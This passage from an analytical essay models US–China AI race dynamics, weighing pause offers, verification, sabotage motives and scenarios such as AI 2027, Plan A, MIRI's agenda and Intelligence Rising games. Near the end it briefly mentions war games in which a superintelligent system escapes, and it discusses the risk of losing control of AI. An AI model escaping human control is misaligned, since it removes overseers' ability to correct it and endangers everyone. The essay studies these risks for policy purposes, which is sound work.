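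Harm arises when the worried state drops precautions it considers necessary. It drops them because holding back alone would greatly reduce its chance of winning and make the world only slightly safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when small leads matter a lot (σ = 0.1), pausing alone cuts the worried state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent. The state estimates that this lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the confident state will probably win with a dangerous system (own calculation).

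The offer looks like a trick partly because a pause would help the worried state whether it was behind or ahead, either by stopping its rival from pulling away or by preserving its own lead. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that China has a motive of this kind to accept a deal, because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement.

Suppose the confident state thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that its rival is really afraid. A frightened rival would offer a pause nine times out of ten, but a rival that was stalling would do so six times out of ten. The offer should raise the confident state's estimate only to 27 per cent. It would learn more if its rival shut down its largest data centre and let inspectors in before asking for anything. If half of frightened rivals would do that but only one in twenty stalling rivals would,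 the estimate should rise from 20 to 71 per cent (own calculation).

An honest state might be unable to prove its good faith. Kokotajlo points out that smugglers have brought so many chips into China that its government may not know where they all are. American negotiators might then assume that China was hiding the chips it couldn't account for.

After a failed offer, the worried state may also consider sabotage. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* gives two motives: a rival may lose control of its AI, or may keep control and become a threat to everyone else. The worried state has both motives, while the confident state has only the second.

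It's unclear which real country would play which part. Kokotajlo thinks that China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He expects Americans to take it more seriously, but also to feel less need for a deal because they are ahead. If he had to choose, he would guess that the United States is less likely to want a deal.

An early sign of such a race would be officials dismissing a rival's safety warnings as propaganda, or offering to pause without inspections. The state worried about AI's dangers could try to avert the race by appealing to fears that its rival shares. Kokotajlo argues that people who dismiss the risk of losing control of AI may still want a deal, because a race could lead to a world war, foreign domination or a dictatorship at home.

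A smaller advantage for the winner would also help. After running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues came to see an agreement protecting the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024). If governments trusted such an agreement, they would be less afraid of losing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a worried state that thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* = 3) holds back even if its rival races, as long as the winner's advantage, *W*, is below about 0.4 (own calculation).

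### When the two conditions add up

Doubt about the danger lowers the expected cost of racing, while a decisive lead raises the reward. With evenly matched states and σ = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival gains

0.318*W* − 0.818*r*(1 + *C*) − *k*,

where *r* is the risk it perceives and *k* is the cost of racing, which Roussel and colleagues leave out (own calculation, like the other figures in this part). The two conditions affect separate terms, so their effects simply add up.

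In these scenarios, *C* = 3 and *k* = 0.1. A state that puts the risk at 15 per cent loses by racing, whether winning brings a modest advantage (−0.50 at *W* = 0.3) or dominance (−0.27 at *W* = 1). The table shows the results for a state that puts the risk at only 1 per cent. In the bottom row, the state also thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that AI will be powerful enough to matter.

| What the state believes about AI | Winning brings a modest advantage (*W* = 0.3) | Winning brings dominance (*W* = 1) |
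|---|---|---|
| It will be powerful and almost certainly safe | Holds back (−0.04) | Races, because the two conditions add up (+0.19) |
| It probably won't be powerful | Holds back (−0.08) | Holds back, because doubt about power offsets the prize (−0.01) |

In this example, neither condition alone makes a state race against a rival that pauses, but both together do. Even then, the state does not race if it puts the chance of powerful AI below 35 per cent. These boundaries depend on *k*, which nobody has measured for a real state.

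The two beliefs are also hard to change separately. People usually explain why superintelligence is dangerous by describing how powerful it would be, so a government that starts to fear it may also start to want it. Suppose that after a warning, a state raises its estimate of the risk from 1 to 15 per cent and also comes to believe that the winner would dominate (*W* rises from 0.3 to 1). Before the warning, the state would pause whether or not its rival did. Afterwards, it has a stronger reason to pause if its rival pauses, but it will race if its rival races, so the warning makes the world safer only if the two states can trust each other.

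### How published scenarios treat the two conditions

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to control AI worldwide. In Light-Touch, governments continue today's limited regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow each other down by threatening to attack AI projects.

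| Scenario | Belief in the danger | A decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Researchers are split, and officials think a rogue AI unlikely | Officials fear that six months could be enough |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | American leaders accept the danger, and China's can't rule it out | Possible in an open race, but a secret project would need more than a decade |
| MIRI: Off Switch and Halt | Countries share enough concern to stop | Nobody may pursue one |
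| MIRI: US National Project | Leaders race despite the danger | The United States must turn its lead into one, but MIRI gives no size |
| MIRI: Light-Touch | Governments see no need for strict rules | Not needed |
| MIRI: Threat of Sabotage | States need only fear each other's power | Large enough to upset the balance of power |
| Intelligence Rising | Most players know more about AI than the public does | Rare, because teams often reach the most advanced AI together |

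*AI 2027* is the easiest scenario to check because its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Alexander credits it with foreseeing the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. Kokotajlo says events are going roughly as he expected, with two differences. The attack on Hugging Face was worse than any misbehaviour the story describes for 2026, and the American government has been more willing to stand up to AI companies than he expected. Both men are judging their own work, though Kokotajlo does mention misses.

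The story's timeline may be too fast. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, but Kokotajlo now gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Diplomacy has so far gone better than in the story. The story's American officials rebuff China's arms control proposals in August 2027, but the actual governments agreed to a dialogue in September 2026, and Trump has since promised joint guardrails. The story's claims about a decisive lead can't be checked until AI does most AI research.

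AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to slow down, publish their research and inspect each other's data centres, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes project member Larsen, who wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

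Plan A deals with the risk of a decisive lead more thoroughly than with disbelief in the danger. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also addresses the risk that one country could become dominant through faster economic growth. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan would therefore confine the fastest growth to zones that all countries could monitor.

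By contrast, the story mostly assumes that leaders believe in the danger. Alexander acknowledges that it stipulates wise American leaders, while other countries behave as they normally would. One reader objected on the project's website that politicians who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to make a deal with China over it. Even after a deal, Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe.

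The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that it happens and avoids total catastrophe (own calculation). Plan A's main steps lie in the future, so there is hardly any record to judge it by.

MIRI's agenda gives no dates either, but MIRI expects governments to become more involved as AI gains strategic importance. The American order of June 2026 and September's accord fit this. However, both rely heavily on companies' cooperation, so American policy is still close to Light-Touch, which MIRI considers unstable. It rates the risk of losing control as high under Light-Touch and the US National Project, medium under Threat of Sabotage, and low under Off Switch and Halt. These ratings are judgements, and MIRI favours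 Off Switch and Halt. None of the four scenarios centres on two governments that disagree about the danger, as the constructed scenario with a worried and a confident state does.

The game Intelligence Rising offers some evidence about how people behave in a race. Its organisers ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. In the original tabletop version, two teams played governments and two played companies, and all four chose their actions at the same time, without knowing the others' choices. Players often stole AI models and broke agreements. When one side was about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Governments usually reacted late, as the American government did in 2026. Several teams often finished together, which also fits the small gaps between the leading American companies.

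Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the game reflects its designers' views. The three facilitators helped design it, decided the results of players' actions, and supplied the findings from memory. Only 17 of the games had written records.

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games of its own. The United States and China agreed to shut down AI in a good number of them, but usually too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped. This suggests people will consider drastic agreements once the danger is plain. The games are weaker evidence about leaders who dismiss the danger. In at least 25 of the Intelligence Rising games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five more games took place at conferences of effective altruists, who tend to be very concerned about AI.
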